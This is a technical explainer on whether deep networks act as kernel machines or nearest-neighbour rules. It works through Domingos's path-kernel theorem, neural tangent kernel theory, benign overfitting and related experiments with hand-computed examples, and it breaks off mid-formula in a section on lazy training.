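# Kernel and Nearest-Neighbor Accounts of What Deep Networks Learn

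## Lookup tables, nearest neighbors, kernels and learned features

Machine learning builds prediction rules from examples. In supervised learning, a developer collects pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as a photograph, and each y is its label, such as "cat". A training procedure uses these pairs to produce a function f that predicts a label from an input. The goal is for f to predict well on inputs outside the training set, an ability called generalization. A deep neural network is one such function. It passes the input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs match the labels.

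There are two broad accounts of how a trained network answers a new input. In similarity-based prediction, the network combines the answers of the training examples, weighting each by its similarity to the new input. In abstraction, training produces an internal variable that treats inputs as alike even though no similarity measure fixed before training would group them. A test for even numbers that works equally well on "8", "eight" and "VIII" would be an abstraction, because the spellings have almost nothing in common. The mathematics of similarity-based prediction is older than deep learning.

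### From stored answers to weighted sums

A lookup table stores the training pairs and answers only for inputs it contains:

f(x) = yᵢ if x = xᵢ, and no answer otherwise.

The nearest-neighbor rule removes the gap by borrowing the label of the closest stored input:

f(x) = yⱼ, where j is the index that makes the distance ‖x − xⱼ‖ smallest.

A common variant takes the k closest examples and averages their labels or uses the most common one. Either way, the prediction depends on how distance is measured. If the distance compares photographs pixel by pixel, a photograph of a cat shifted slightly to the left may be closer to a photograph of a dog than to the original.

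A smoother rule lets every example contribute. It needs a kernel, a function K(x, x') that scores how alike two inputs are and equals a dot product of their features. Features are numbers computed from an input. If the features of a number x are x and x², the corresponding kernel is K(x, x') = xx' + x²x'². A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values:

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x).

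Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, give the coefficients that make this function pass through every training label. The coefficients α solve Kα = y, where K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and y is the vector of labels. Of the many functions that pass through the data, this one has the smallest norm, a measure of size that for common kernels penalizes rough functions.

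Two training points are enough to work an example by hand. Take the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the Gaussian kernel K(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²). Each point has likeness 1 to itself, and the points have likeness exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 to each other, so the coefficients must satisfy

α₁ + 0.368α₂ = 0

0.368α₁ + α₂ = 1

The solution is α₁ ≈ −0.426 and α₂ ≈ 1.157. The example with label 0 receives a negative coefficient, which cancels the other example's contribution at x = 0, so a kernel machine does more than average nearby labels. At x = 0.5 both kernel values equal exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.779, and the prediction is 0.779 × (1.157 − 0.426) ≈ 0.57. The prediction drops to 0.42 at x = 2, 0.02 at x = 3, and about 8 × 10⁻³⁶ at x = 10. This return to zero comes from the kernel, which is nearly zero between x = 10 and either training example, and not from any pattern in the two data points.

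### Features that training can change

Somebody chooses a kernel machine's features before training, but a neural network's can change during training. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the current answers are, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

When a linear model f(x) = w·x is trained with squared error, a gradient step on example i subtracts a multiple of that example's input from the weights: w ← w − ηeᵢxᵢ, where η is the step size and eᵢ the current error. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) derive the kernel formula from this update. If w starts at zero, then after any number of steps it is a sum of multiples of training inputs, so the prediction is f(x) = Σ αᵢ(xᵢ·x). The model therefore predicts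 exactly as a kernel machine would with the dot product as its kernel, even if the developer deletes the training data and keeps only w.

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = w·h(x), where h(x) = σ(Vx), V is another set of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The list of numbers h(x) is the network's internal representation of the input. If V stays fixed and only w changes, h is a preset list of features, which is why Belkin and colleagues describe kernel machines as two-layer networks with a fixed first layer. If V also changes, the features change during training, and two inputs that began far apart in h can end up close together. The short derivation above then no longer applies, and writing the network as a sum over examples again requires a more elaborate construction, the path kernel. The exception is the limit of infinite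 width, where suitably set-up networks keep a constant kernel called the neural tangent kernel.

Language models fit the same scheme. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The input is a stretch of text, called the context, and the label is the next token. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A lookup table would be nearly useless because a long context almost never exactly repeats an earlier one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible contexts of ten tokens. Many contexts also allow several continuations, so even the best possible predictor will often assign a low probability to the actual next token.

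### Exact fitting and noisy labels

Training labels contain errors and random variation, and a rule that fits them exactly reproduces both. Statistics textbooks long treated exact fitting as a sign that a rule would predict badly. The nearest-neighbor rule was an old exception. It fits its training data exactly, since every stored input is its own nearest neighbor, yet Cover and Hart (1967) proved a guarantee on its prediction error in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*.

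The argument for two classes is short. Suppose that at some location x the label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best possible rule predicts the more frequent label and errs with probability min(p, 1 − p). As the training set grows, the nearest neighbor of x moves ever closer, so its label behaves like a second, independent draw with the same p. The rule errs when the draws disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.9 the best rule errs 10 percent of the time and the nearest neighbor 18 percent. Averaging over all locations gives

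R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*),

where R is the error of the nearest-neighbor rule in the limit of infinite data and R* is the Bayes error, the lowest error any rule can reach. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, put it this way: half the classification information in an infinite sample is in the nearest neighbor. The bound gives no indication of how much data a real problem needs, and in high dimension the nearest neighbor may be far away.

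Experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can memorize their training labels. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with randomly assigned ones. A small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights fit 100 percent of the training labels both times. On test images, it scored 85.75 percent after training on true labels with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, and 9.78 percent, which is chance level, after training on random labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fit 95.2 percent of the random labels. Networks also fit their training labels when the experimenters replaced the photographs with pure noise.

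So the same architecture, trained the same way, can memorize a table of meaningless answers, and its success on real labels can't be explained by a lack of capacity to memorize. In the same experiments, a plain network with three fully connected hidden layers also reproduced every true training label in CIFAR-10, but it classified only 52.39 percent of the test images correctly. Networks that fit their training data exactly can therefore make good, mediocre or worthless predictions, and an exact fit alone doesn't show how a network predicts.

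Memorizing also changes a network's internal features. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels sometimes helped networks when they were later trained on new images, and sometimes hurt them because their later layers had specialized. A single training run can store arbitrary answers and also learn real properties of the images.

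Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in kernel machines, whose features are fixed. They fitted six real datasets and two artificial ones exactly, sometimes after corrupting some of the labels. On an artificial problem where the best possible error was about 15.9 percent, the exact fit stayed within 5 percent of the optimum. Even with 80 percent of the labels corrupted, the predictions remained well above chance. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖/σ), fitted noise much more easily than the Gaussian kernel. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it needed 7 passes through the data to fit random labels and 4 to fit the true ones, while the Gaussian needed 873 and 20. Their test accuracy was still very similar. So depth is unlikely to be why exact fitting can be harmless.

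*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) gives a geometric reason why a rule can fit a wrong label exactly while limiting the error to a small region nearby. Suppose the correct label is 1 everywhere in a triangle, or in its d-dimensional equivalent with d + 1 corners, but one corner is wrongly labeled −1. Linear interpolation between the corners then gives wrong predictions only in a half-size copy of the shape next to the bad corner. This copy takes up 1/2ᵈ of the volume, which is a quarter in the plane and less than a tenth of a percent in ten dimensions. Weighted averages can behave similarly if an example's weight, such as 1/‖x − xᵢ‖^α, grows without limit as x approaches xᵢ. The statistical survey *Deep learning* (2021) describes the result as a smooth estimate with small spikes at the data points, and Belkin reports that with a suitable exponent such a rule approaches the best possible prediction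 as data accumulate.

Work on these averages, including *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025), distinguishes harmless overfitting from a "tempered" kind, in which noise does some lasting damage to the predictions without ruining them. The nearest-neighbor rule is a simple example of the tempered kind, with an error of 18 percent when the lowest possible is 10.

Researchers still dispute whether all this amounts to an explanation. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that decades-old frameworks can formally account for much of it. On this account, a flexible model with a bias toward simple solutions can fit noise and still predict well. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) reply that classical theorems tie good generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and say they know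 of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single fitted function. The available guarantees for single functions are informative only if the data suit the chosen notion of simplicity. That seems right, and it applies to kernels because a kernel defines one such notion, and its success depends on whether its measure of similarity suits the task.

### Three separate questions

The claim that a network "is really" a nearest-neighbor device usually conflates several questions. The two training points from the worked example are enough to distinguish them. The table adds a weighted average, which divides the sum of kernel-weighted labels by the sum of the kernel values, and a kernel machine whose kernel is the product xx'.

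| Rule, given (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Prediction at x = 0.5 | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | none | none |
| Nearest neighbor | tie between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average, Gaussian kernel | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kernel machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.57 | almost 0 |
| Kernel machine, kernel xx' | 0.5 | 10 |

For every rule here that gives an answer, the prediction can be written as a sum over training examples. That includes the last row, the straight line f(x) = x, which most people would call a learned trend rather than a comparison with stored cases. Knowing that such a sum exists, without knowing the kernel, therefore reveals very little about what the function does.

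Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network's measure of similarity was fixed in advance or produced by training. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues applied a Gaussian kernel to raw pixels and got 46 percent test error. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters, the error fell to 17 percent. The fully trained Inception network, without data augmentation or other explicit regularization, had an error of 14.25 percent. Most of the improvement over raw pixels was therefore possible without learning features from the data, so evidence for learned similarity has to come from observing how features change during training, or from tasks on which every reasonable fixed kernel does badly.

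Far from every training example, the prediction of a Gaussian kernel machine returns to zero. Gaussian process regression, its probabilistic relative, returns to a default that the user set before seeing any data, which *Local Random Feature Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel* (2022) treats as desirable. The nearest-neighbor rule keeps repeating the label of the outermost example. The guarantees and experiments on exact fitting do not address these predictions, because they cover only new inputs from the same source as the training data. A correct answer far from the examples does not prove that the model has learned an abstraction. If the true relation is y = x, the kernel xx' gives the right answer at x = 10 only because somebody chose, before training, a kernel that suits straight lines.

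## Writing a trained network as a weighted sum over its training examples

A linear model trained by gradient descent is a kernel machine because every step adds a multiple of some training input to its weights. We can track each training example's contribution in the same way for any model whose output changes smoothly with its weights. Domingos (2020) did this in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* and argued that deep networks are approximately a method that memorizes its training data and predicts by comparing new inputs with it.

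### The derivation

Let f(x) be the output of a model with weights w₁, …, w_d, and let the loss L be the sum of the losses on the individual training examples. Gradient descent changes each weight by −η ∂L/∂wⱼ at every step. Domingos lets the step size η shrink toward zero, so that the jumps merge into a smooth curve called a gradient flow:

dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ.

As the weights move, so does the prediction at a new input x. By the chain rule,

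df(x)/dt = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt) = −Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(∂L/∂wⱼ).

The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs. A second use of the chain rule therefore gives

∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ,

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output f(xᵢ). For the squared error ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², it is simply the current error, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Substituting this and changing the order of the sums gives

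df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, x') = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(∂f(x')/∂wⱼ).

Kₜ is the tangent kernel, the dot product of the model's gradients at two inputs at time t. Two inputs are alike in this sense if the same small changes to the weights move both outputs in the same direction. When the output at xᵢ is too low and Kₜ(x, xᵢ) is positive, correcting the error at xᵢ also raises the output at x.

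Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

This is already a sum over training examples, added to the output f₀(x) of the untrained model. To make it look like a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel, P(x, xᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ), where aᵢ(x) = −∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / P(x, xᵢ).

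The coefficient aᵢ(x) is an average of −ℓ′ᵢ over training, weighted at each moment by the tangent kernel, which measures how alike x and xᵢ are then. This is only loosely an average, because the kernel can be negative. If its positive and negative values cancel over training, P is zero and dividing by it is impossible, but the integral before the division is still valid.

### Domingos's conclusions

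Integrating the weight updates in the same way shows that the final weights equal the initial weights plus a sum of training-example gradients, each scaled by the errors made during training. Domingos therefore describes the weights as a superposition of the training examples. An ordinary kernel machine stores its examples separately and compares the query with each one, whereas a network stores them all in the same d weights and compares the query with all of them at once. The network's storage and running time therefore do not grow with the number of examples. On this account, the architecture's role is to build knowledge of the task into the kernel. For example, a convolutional network yields a kernel that tolerates shifted images.

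Domingos's most contentious conclusion is that a deep network's features are gradients of a function specified in advance, and that "all that gradient descent does is select features from this space." This contradicts the common view that deep networks succeed through representation learning, that is, by discovering new features of the data. He also uses the theorem to explain why networks can become unreliable as a query moves away from the nearest training example, which he considers normal for kernel estimators in high dimensions.

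### Two models trained on one example

Suppose the model f(x) = wx starts at w = 0 and is trained on the single example (1, 2) with half the squared error as its loss. Under gradient flow, dw/dt = 2 − w, so w(t) = 2(1 − e⁻ᵗ). The derivative of f with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel between x and the training input 1 is x throughout training. After training for time T, the path kernel is Tx and the coefficient is 2(1 − e⁻ᵀ)/T. Their product is the model's output, 2(1 − e⁻ᵀ)x, which approaches 2x as T grows.

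At x = 1,000 the model predicts 2,000, and that prediction is a sum over a single stored example 999 units away. A model in kernel form therefore need not rely on nearby examples, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a kernel that fades with distance, like the Gaussian, rather than one that grows, like this one. Using the theorem to explain brittleness requires a further argument that the path kernels of real networks fade with distance. Domingos himself notes that the peaks of a sine wave are close together in gradient space however far apart they are as inputs.

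The example also shows that a trained model need not store its training examples. Training on (2, 4), or on a million points along the same line, would end at the same weight, w = 2, so nobody could recover the training set from the weight.

Now replace w with a product of two weights, f(x) = uvx, and train on the same example from u = v = 0.1. The derivatives with respect to u and v are vx and ux, so

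K(x, x') = (u² + v²)xx'.

At x = x' = 1 the tangent kernel starts at 0.02. The two weights stay equal during training and approach √2, where uv = 2, so the kernel approaches 4. The untrained model contributes 0.01x to the final prediction and the stored example contributes 1.99x. The trained model is the same straight line as before, but training has made the similarity between the stored input and every other input 200 times larger.

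Training changes only the scale of the kernel here. With a second input feature, it can also change which inputs the kernel treats as similar. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, every weight starts at 0.1, and the network is trained on the input (1, 0) with label 2. The kernel starts as 0.02(x₁x₁' + x₂x₂') and approaches 4x₁x₁' + 0.02x₂x₂', because x₂ is 0 in the training example and so u₂ and v₂ never change. The kernel value between the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) rises from 0 to 3.98. If the kernel is normalized so that every input has similarity 1 with itself, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.99. The path kernel sums the kernel over the whole of training, so it includes similarity that training produced.

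### Objections and replies

In Domingos's formula, a training example's coefficient depends on the query, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. Suppose the model's output at some training example is too low by 1 in the first half of training and by 0.2 in the second. The tangent kernel between this example and query A is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second, while for query B it is 1 and then 3. The two queries have equal path kernels with the example, but the coefficient is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.8 for A and (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4 for B.

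If the coefficients can depend on the query x, almost any function can be written as a weighted sum over the training examples. Even a single example x₁ is enough, since any function g equals a₁(x)K(x, x₁) with a₁(x) = g(x)/K(x, x₁), wherever the kernel is nonzero. Anything informative in the theorem must therefore come from the particular kernel and coefficients that training produces.

Domingos acknowledges the dependence in a remark directly after his proof. He answers that the coefficients still behave like ordinary example weights, since an example counts for more if the loss was more sensitive to it, and that the query enters the learned part of the model only through kernel values. He also offers a version without the division, which moves the loss derivative inside the kernel and sets every coefficient to −1. But the resulting function is not symmetric in its two inputs, as a kernel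 must be, because the added factor depends on the training example and not on the query. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, raise this objection to a similar formula from 2021.

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) offers a better defense, which is to stop before the division. At each moment of training, the rate of change of the network's output is exactly a kernel machine, with coefficients −ℓ′ᵢ(t) that are the same for every query. This needs no averaging, but it describes a succession of kernel machines, each with its own kernel, rather than the single one that Domingos's title suggests.

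Another objection is that nobody knows the path kernel until training is over. A researcher can work out in advance which functions a Gaussian kernel will learn easily. Outside the infinite-width limit, the path kernel depends on the weights throughout training, which depend on the data and the labels. Domingos can reply that his definition allows kernel machines to have learned kernels, and that the architecture fixes the set of possible gradients in advance. But by selecting from that set, training made the two-feature model treat (1, 1) and (1, −1) as nearly the same input. If that counts as selection, then so does most of what other researchers call representation learning, and the disagreement is largely about words.

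The most serious difficulty is the theorem's generality. The derivation uses the chain rule and gradient flow and makes no assumptions about layers, data or test accuracy. To the extent that the theorem covers the image networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, it covers the one that learned true labels and the one that memorized random labels equally well. It would also cover a network that had learned to recognize even numbers in any notation. Because the identity holds both for networks that memorize and for networks that abstract, it cannot be evidence that a given network does one or the other. It is still useful as a measurement, because the terms of the sum show which examples pushed a particular prediction up or down. Some methods for estimating influence use the same gradient products.

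### Finite steps and practical optimizers

Real training takes steps of finite size, so Courtois and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over steps. They prove that the remaining error is at most on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. In one of their experiments, with 10,000 steps of size 0.01, that sum equals 1, so the bound alone does not guarantee a close match. For linear models, the error is zero.

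Bell and colleagues eliminate the error. During one step, the weights move along a straight line, and the gradients at the training examples, computed at the start of the step, determine its direction. The gradient at the query changes along the line. Averaging the query's gradient over the line and taking its dot product with the fixed training gradients gives the exact change in the output.

In the model f(x) = uvx with u = v = 0.1, a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 moves both weights to 0.1199 and changes the prediction at x = 1 to 0.01438. Using the tangent kernel from the start of the step, which is 0.02, gives a prediction of 0.01398, slightly too low. Averaging the query's gradient over the step instead gives a kernel value of 0.02199 and the correct prediction.

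Adding up the steps produces a collection of kernel machines, one per step. Bell and colleagues can merge them into a single kernel machine if the loss derivative stays constant during training and the untrained network gives the same output for every input. They meet the output condition by starting the last layer's weights at zero. They get a constant derivative by treating log-probabilities as the network's output. The classification loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, and its derivative is always −1. The shrinking errors now appear in the gradients and hence in the kernel. Domingos, who takes the probability p itself as the output, gets a derivative of −1/p for the same loss. How much of a prediction belongs to the "coefficient" and how much to the "similarity" thus depends partly on which quantity one treats as the network's output.

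Bell and colleagues tested their formula on an artificial problem with three classes in 100 dimensions, where it reproduced a small network's outputs to machine precision. On MNIST, the formula matched a convolutional network poorly when they evaluated the query's gradient at a single point in each training step, as earlier versions do, but accurately when they used 200 points. Kernel values on the artificial problem did not follow ordinary distance, and the predictions remained confident far from the training data. They took this as support for the idea that a network mostly fits a spatial transformation using a wide range of data and then does a simple calculation, which is quite different from retrieving a few cases similar to the query.

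Most practical training also uses random batches of examples and an optimizer that modifies the plain gradient. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) prove versions of the theorem for four common training methods.

| Training method | How an example's gradient enters the sum | Order of the leftover error |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | Dot product with the query's gradient at the same moment | η |
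| With momentum | Earlier gradients also count, with exponentially fading weight | η |
| RMSprop | Weight directions with large recent gradients count for less | η |
| Adam | Combines fading memory with rescaled directions | √η |

These results describe the output averaged over the random choice of batches, not the output of a single network. They also require smooth functions. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink at zero, so it is not smooth, and Guo and colleagues leave a rigorous extension to it for future work. Momentum also complicates the kernel interpretation because it makes the kernel compare the query's gradient at one time with an example's gradient at an earlier time, and this comparison is generally not symmetric.

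A follow-up paper keeps the largest part of the error instead of discarding it. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, start from the fact that gradient descent with finite steps follows a slightly different curve from the ideal flow:

dw/dt = −∇L − (η/2)H∇L + terms of order η²,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Repeating Domingos's derivation along this curve adds a second sum over the training examples, with a factor of η/2 and the curvature kernel ∇f(x)ᵀH∇f(x'). This kernel gives more weight to shared gradient directions in which the loss curves steeply. The remaining error is of order η².

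For f(x) = wx and the example (1, 2), H equals 1. Ten steps of size 0.1 bring w to 1.303, while the ideal flow reaches 1.264 in the same training time. On the corrected curve, the path-kernel term contributes 1.238 and the curvature term 0.062, for a total of 1.300.

Random batches add a further term,

(η/2) Tr(∇²f(x) Σ),

where ∇²f(x) describes how the output at the query curves as the weights change and Σ is the covariance of the batch noise. It is larger for small batches, since Σ shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the batch size. Unlike the other corrections, this term does not compare the query's gradient with any example's gradient. At this level of precision, the expected prediction is no longer purely a sum of errors weighted by similarity.

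### Predictions away from the training examples

Courtois and colleagues tested Domingos's interpretation on the task of filling in the outline of a connected shape. A simple algorithm solves this task exactly by scanning each row from left to right and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every boundary crossing, and a deep enough network can implement it. The researchers generated 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images, reduced them to 128 × 128 pixels, and trained a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several scales.

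The U-Net reached an intersection over union of 99.80 percent. This score is the area shared by the predicted and true shapes divided by the total area they cover together. The network also filled several unseen shapes that might confuse a person, but its score fell to 51 percent on a more complicated one. Courtois and colleagues conclude that it relied on comparison with known examples and had not learned the exact algorithm.

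The failure shows that the network lacked the exact rule, but not that it compared inputs with training examples. A learned rule that works only up to some level of complexity would fail in the same way. Calculating the tangent kernel for the U-Net would have taken too much compute, so the experiment contains no direct evidence of such comparisons. The theorem that Courtois and colleagues had proved also does not cover the U-Net's optimizer.

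In their one-dimensional experiments, the input was a row of 128 zeros and ones, and at each position the network had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd. The researchers designed a convolutional architecture by hand that could solve the task with two channels per layer. With fewer than eight channels, training found the solution only if it started very close to it. With eight or more, it didn't need to start close. A network trained on rows with ten ones had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on rows with twenty. But after a slight change to the width of one filter, training no longer converged. With extra layers, it converged to an approximate solution whose error rose from about 10⁻³ on rows with ten ones to 10⁻² on rows with twenty.

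Another test used a smooth network and plain gradient descent on all the examples, which meets the theorem's conditions. Each input was a row of 64 positions containing exactly two ones, and the network had to determine whether position 32 lay between them. Nearest neighbors in the input space don't solve this, because inputs at the same distance from a query can have different labels. After training on 1,024 examples, the network was correct on all 2,016 possible inputs. A two-dimensional map of its gradients showed three groups: both ones to the left of the center, both to the right, and one on each side. The path-kernel sum describes this network, yet the network learned a rule that works everywhere in its small domain. With more than two ones, plain gradient descent lost accuracy outside the training set and switching to Adam fixed the problem, so the training method can matter as much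 as the architecture.

Guo and colleagues observed the same kind of learned similarity in larger networks. They trained a classifier to separate points on a circle from points inside it. A point's 100 nearest neighbors in the plane included both classes, but its 100 nearest neighbors under the tangent kernel increasingly shared its label as training went on. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, similarity rose during training between images of the same class and fell toward zero between images of different classes. They call this a "feature-space memory" from which the network retrieves stored information. The observations are equally consistent with the network having learned an abstraction, since a network that had learned a perfect test for the class would probably also group its gradients by class.

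They also showed that a linear classifier can separate the classes using the tangent features. This adds little evidence, because Courtois and colleagues had already shown that a network with a linear last layer is a linear function of its tangent features. If such a network classifies every example correctly, a linear classifier on those features can too.

The learned similarity had limits. In the gradient space of a network trained on handwritten digits 0 to 4, the digits 5 to 9 formed no distinct groups. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits recognized most printed digits fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy tended to be higher for digits whose printed and handwritten versions had similar gradients.

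A much smaller model shows one way such failures arise. Guo and colleagues fitted the line y = 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98, using six ReLU neurons that each switch on above a threshold. The test error fell steadily when all six thresholds started at 1, but stayed higher when one started at 2. That neuron was off for every training input, so its gradient was zero and training never adjusted it. Above x = 2 it switches on, and its untrained output contributes to the prediction.

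## Very wide networks that act as a fixed kernel

In very wide networks, researchers can work out the path kernel before training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that, under a standard scaling of the weights, the tangent kernel approaches the constant neural tangent kernel (NTK) as the number of neurons in each hidden layer goes to infinity. In this fixed-kernel regime, or lazy training, the network is an ordinary kernel machine. Its measure of similarity depends on the architecture and initialization but not on the data, which rules out abstraction by definition.

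### Why the kernel stays constant

Each neuron in a wide network adds up signals from n neurons in the layer below. Jacot and colleagues start every weight at a random value of typical size 1 and divide each sum by √n. The n random terms partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √n, and dividing by √n keeps signals the same size at every width. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up instead of canceling. If n weights each move by about 1/√n, and the scaling multiplies each effect by another 1/√n, the output changes by about 1. A wider network can therefore fit the same labels with smaller changes to each weight.

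A wider version of the earlier model f(x) = uvx shows this exactly. Let

f(x) = (1/√n)(u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ)x,

where half the pairs start at u = v = 1 and the other half at u = 1, v = −1, so that the untrained output is zero. The tangent kernel starts at 2xx'. Gradient flow on the single example (1, 2) ends at f(x) = 2x for every n, and the kernel ends at 2√(1 + 4/n)xx'.

| Width n | Final value of a weight in the pairs that start at u = v = 1 | Growth of the kernel |
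|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.55 | 41% |
| 100 | 1.10 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.02% |

The kernel changes even less than the weights because half the pairs grow while the other half shrink.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured the same effect in networks with three hidden layers, which they trained on 128 MNIST digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell in proportion to 1/√n, and in the middle layers it fell in proportion to 1/n. The kernel's relative change also fell roughly as 1/n. They proved that with a fixed training set and a small enough learning rate, a wide network stays close throughout training to its linearization,

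f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ are the initial weights and f₀ is the untrained network. This model is linear in the weights but usually not in the input x.

Jacot and colleagues give a formula that builds the limiting kernel one layer at a time. Apart from a constant for the biases, adding a layer to a network with kernel K gives

K_new(x, x') = K(x, x')S(x, x') + A(x, x').

Here A is the average product of a hidden neuron's outputs on the two inputs, and S is the average product of its activation function's slopes at those inputs. For ReLU neurons, S is the probability that a random neuron is on for both inputs. A comes from training the last layer, and KS comes from training the layers below it. The lower layers therefore contribute to learning, even though the change in each hidden neuron's output shrinks toward zero as the width grows.

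### The closed-form prediction

A constant kernel makes it possible to calculate the result of training without running it. Let X be the list of training inputs, y their labels and f₀(X) the untrained network's outputs on them. With squared error, gradient flow ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

The last factor, y − f₀(X), is the list of errors that training must correct. As in any kernel machine that fits its data exactly, the inverse of the kernel matrix K(X, X) turns these errors into coefficients that account for the similarity between training examples. Suppose two examples each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.9 to each other. If both errors are 1, each example gets a coefficient of only 0.53, because correcting one mostly corrects the other. If the errors are 1 and 0, the coefficients are 5.26 and −4.74, because two inputs that are nearly the same under the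 kernel need different corrections. K(x, X) then weights each coefficient by the similarity of its training example to the new input. The coefficients are the same for every query, unlike those in Domingos's formula.

The first term, f₀(x), comes from the random initialization. It averages to zero over many initializations, but in a single network it adds some randomness to predictions away from the training data. The formula fits the training labels exactly whenever K(X, X) has an inverse. Jacot and colleagues proved that the inverse exists for distinct inputs of equal length and a broad class of activation functions. A network in this regime can therefore memorize even random labels.

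Stopping training early changes the answer predictably, because errors shrink fastest along the kernel matrix's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457, for an eigenvector that is nearly constant across the digits, and the second largest was 0.00108. Errors along the second eigenvector therefore shrink about 42 times more slowly than errors along the first.

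### Classification

Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, the loss −log p from language modeling, instead of squared error. If a label puts all the probability on one class, no finite output brings this loss to zero. With unlimited training the outputs keep growing, and the weights eventually leave the region where the kernel is constant. Lee and colleagues saw this in experiments, where the linearization could become much less accurate late in training.

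Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that either of two changes keeps the kernel constant. A developer can add a penalty (β/2)‖w − w₀‖², which pulls the weights toward their initial values, or use soft labels that give every class some probability. With the penalty, the trained network approaches

f(x) = f₀(x) + (1/β) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(pᵢ − qᵢ),

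where pᵢ is the list of label probabilities for example i and qᵢ is the list of probabilities that the trained model predicts for it. Each example thus counts in proportion to the error that remains on it. If β = 0.1 and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the example's coefficient for that class is 0.5. Unlike the formula for squared error, this one has the answer on both sides, because the qᵢ depend on f, so a computer has to solve for the outputs on the training set first.

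Ordinary language-model training meets neither condition, because each label is a single next token and no penalty ties the weights to their starting values. Failing these conditions does not by itself show that the kernel changes much in practice, because Jacot and colleagues' theorem also covers losses such as cross-entropy for any fixed training time.

### Output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the fixed-kernel regime comes from the scale of the output and can occur at any width. In the example above, keep only two pairs of weights and multiply the output by α:

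f(x) = α(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x.

With the same starting values and training example, the kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + 1/α²). The increase is 41 percent for α = 1 but 0.005 percent for α = 100, so a model with four weights can be in the fixed-kernel regime. A very wide network can also stay outside that regime. If the wide model divides its sum by n instead of √n, the kernel grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.24, at every width.

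Chizat and colleagues derive a general criterion for squared error. A model trains in the fixed-kernel regime if

‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

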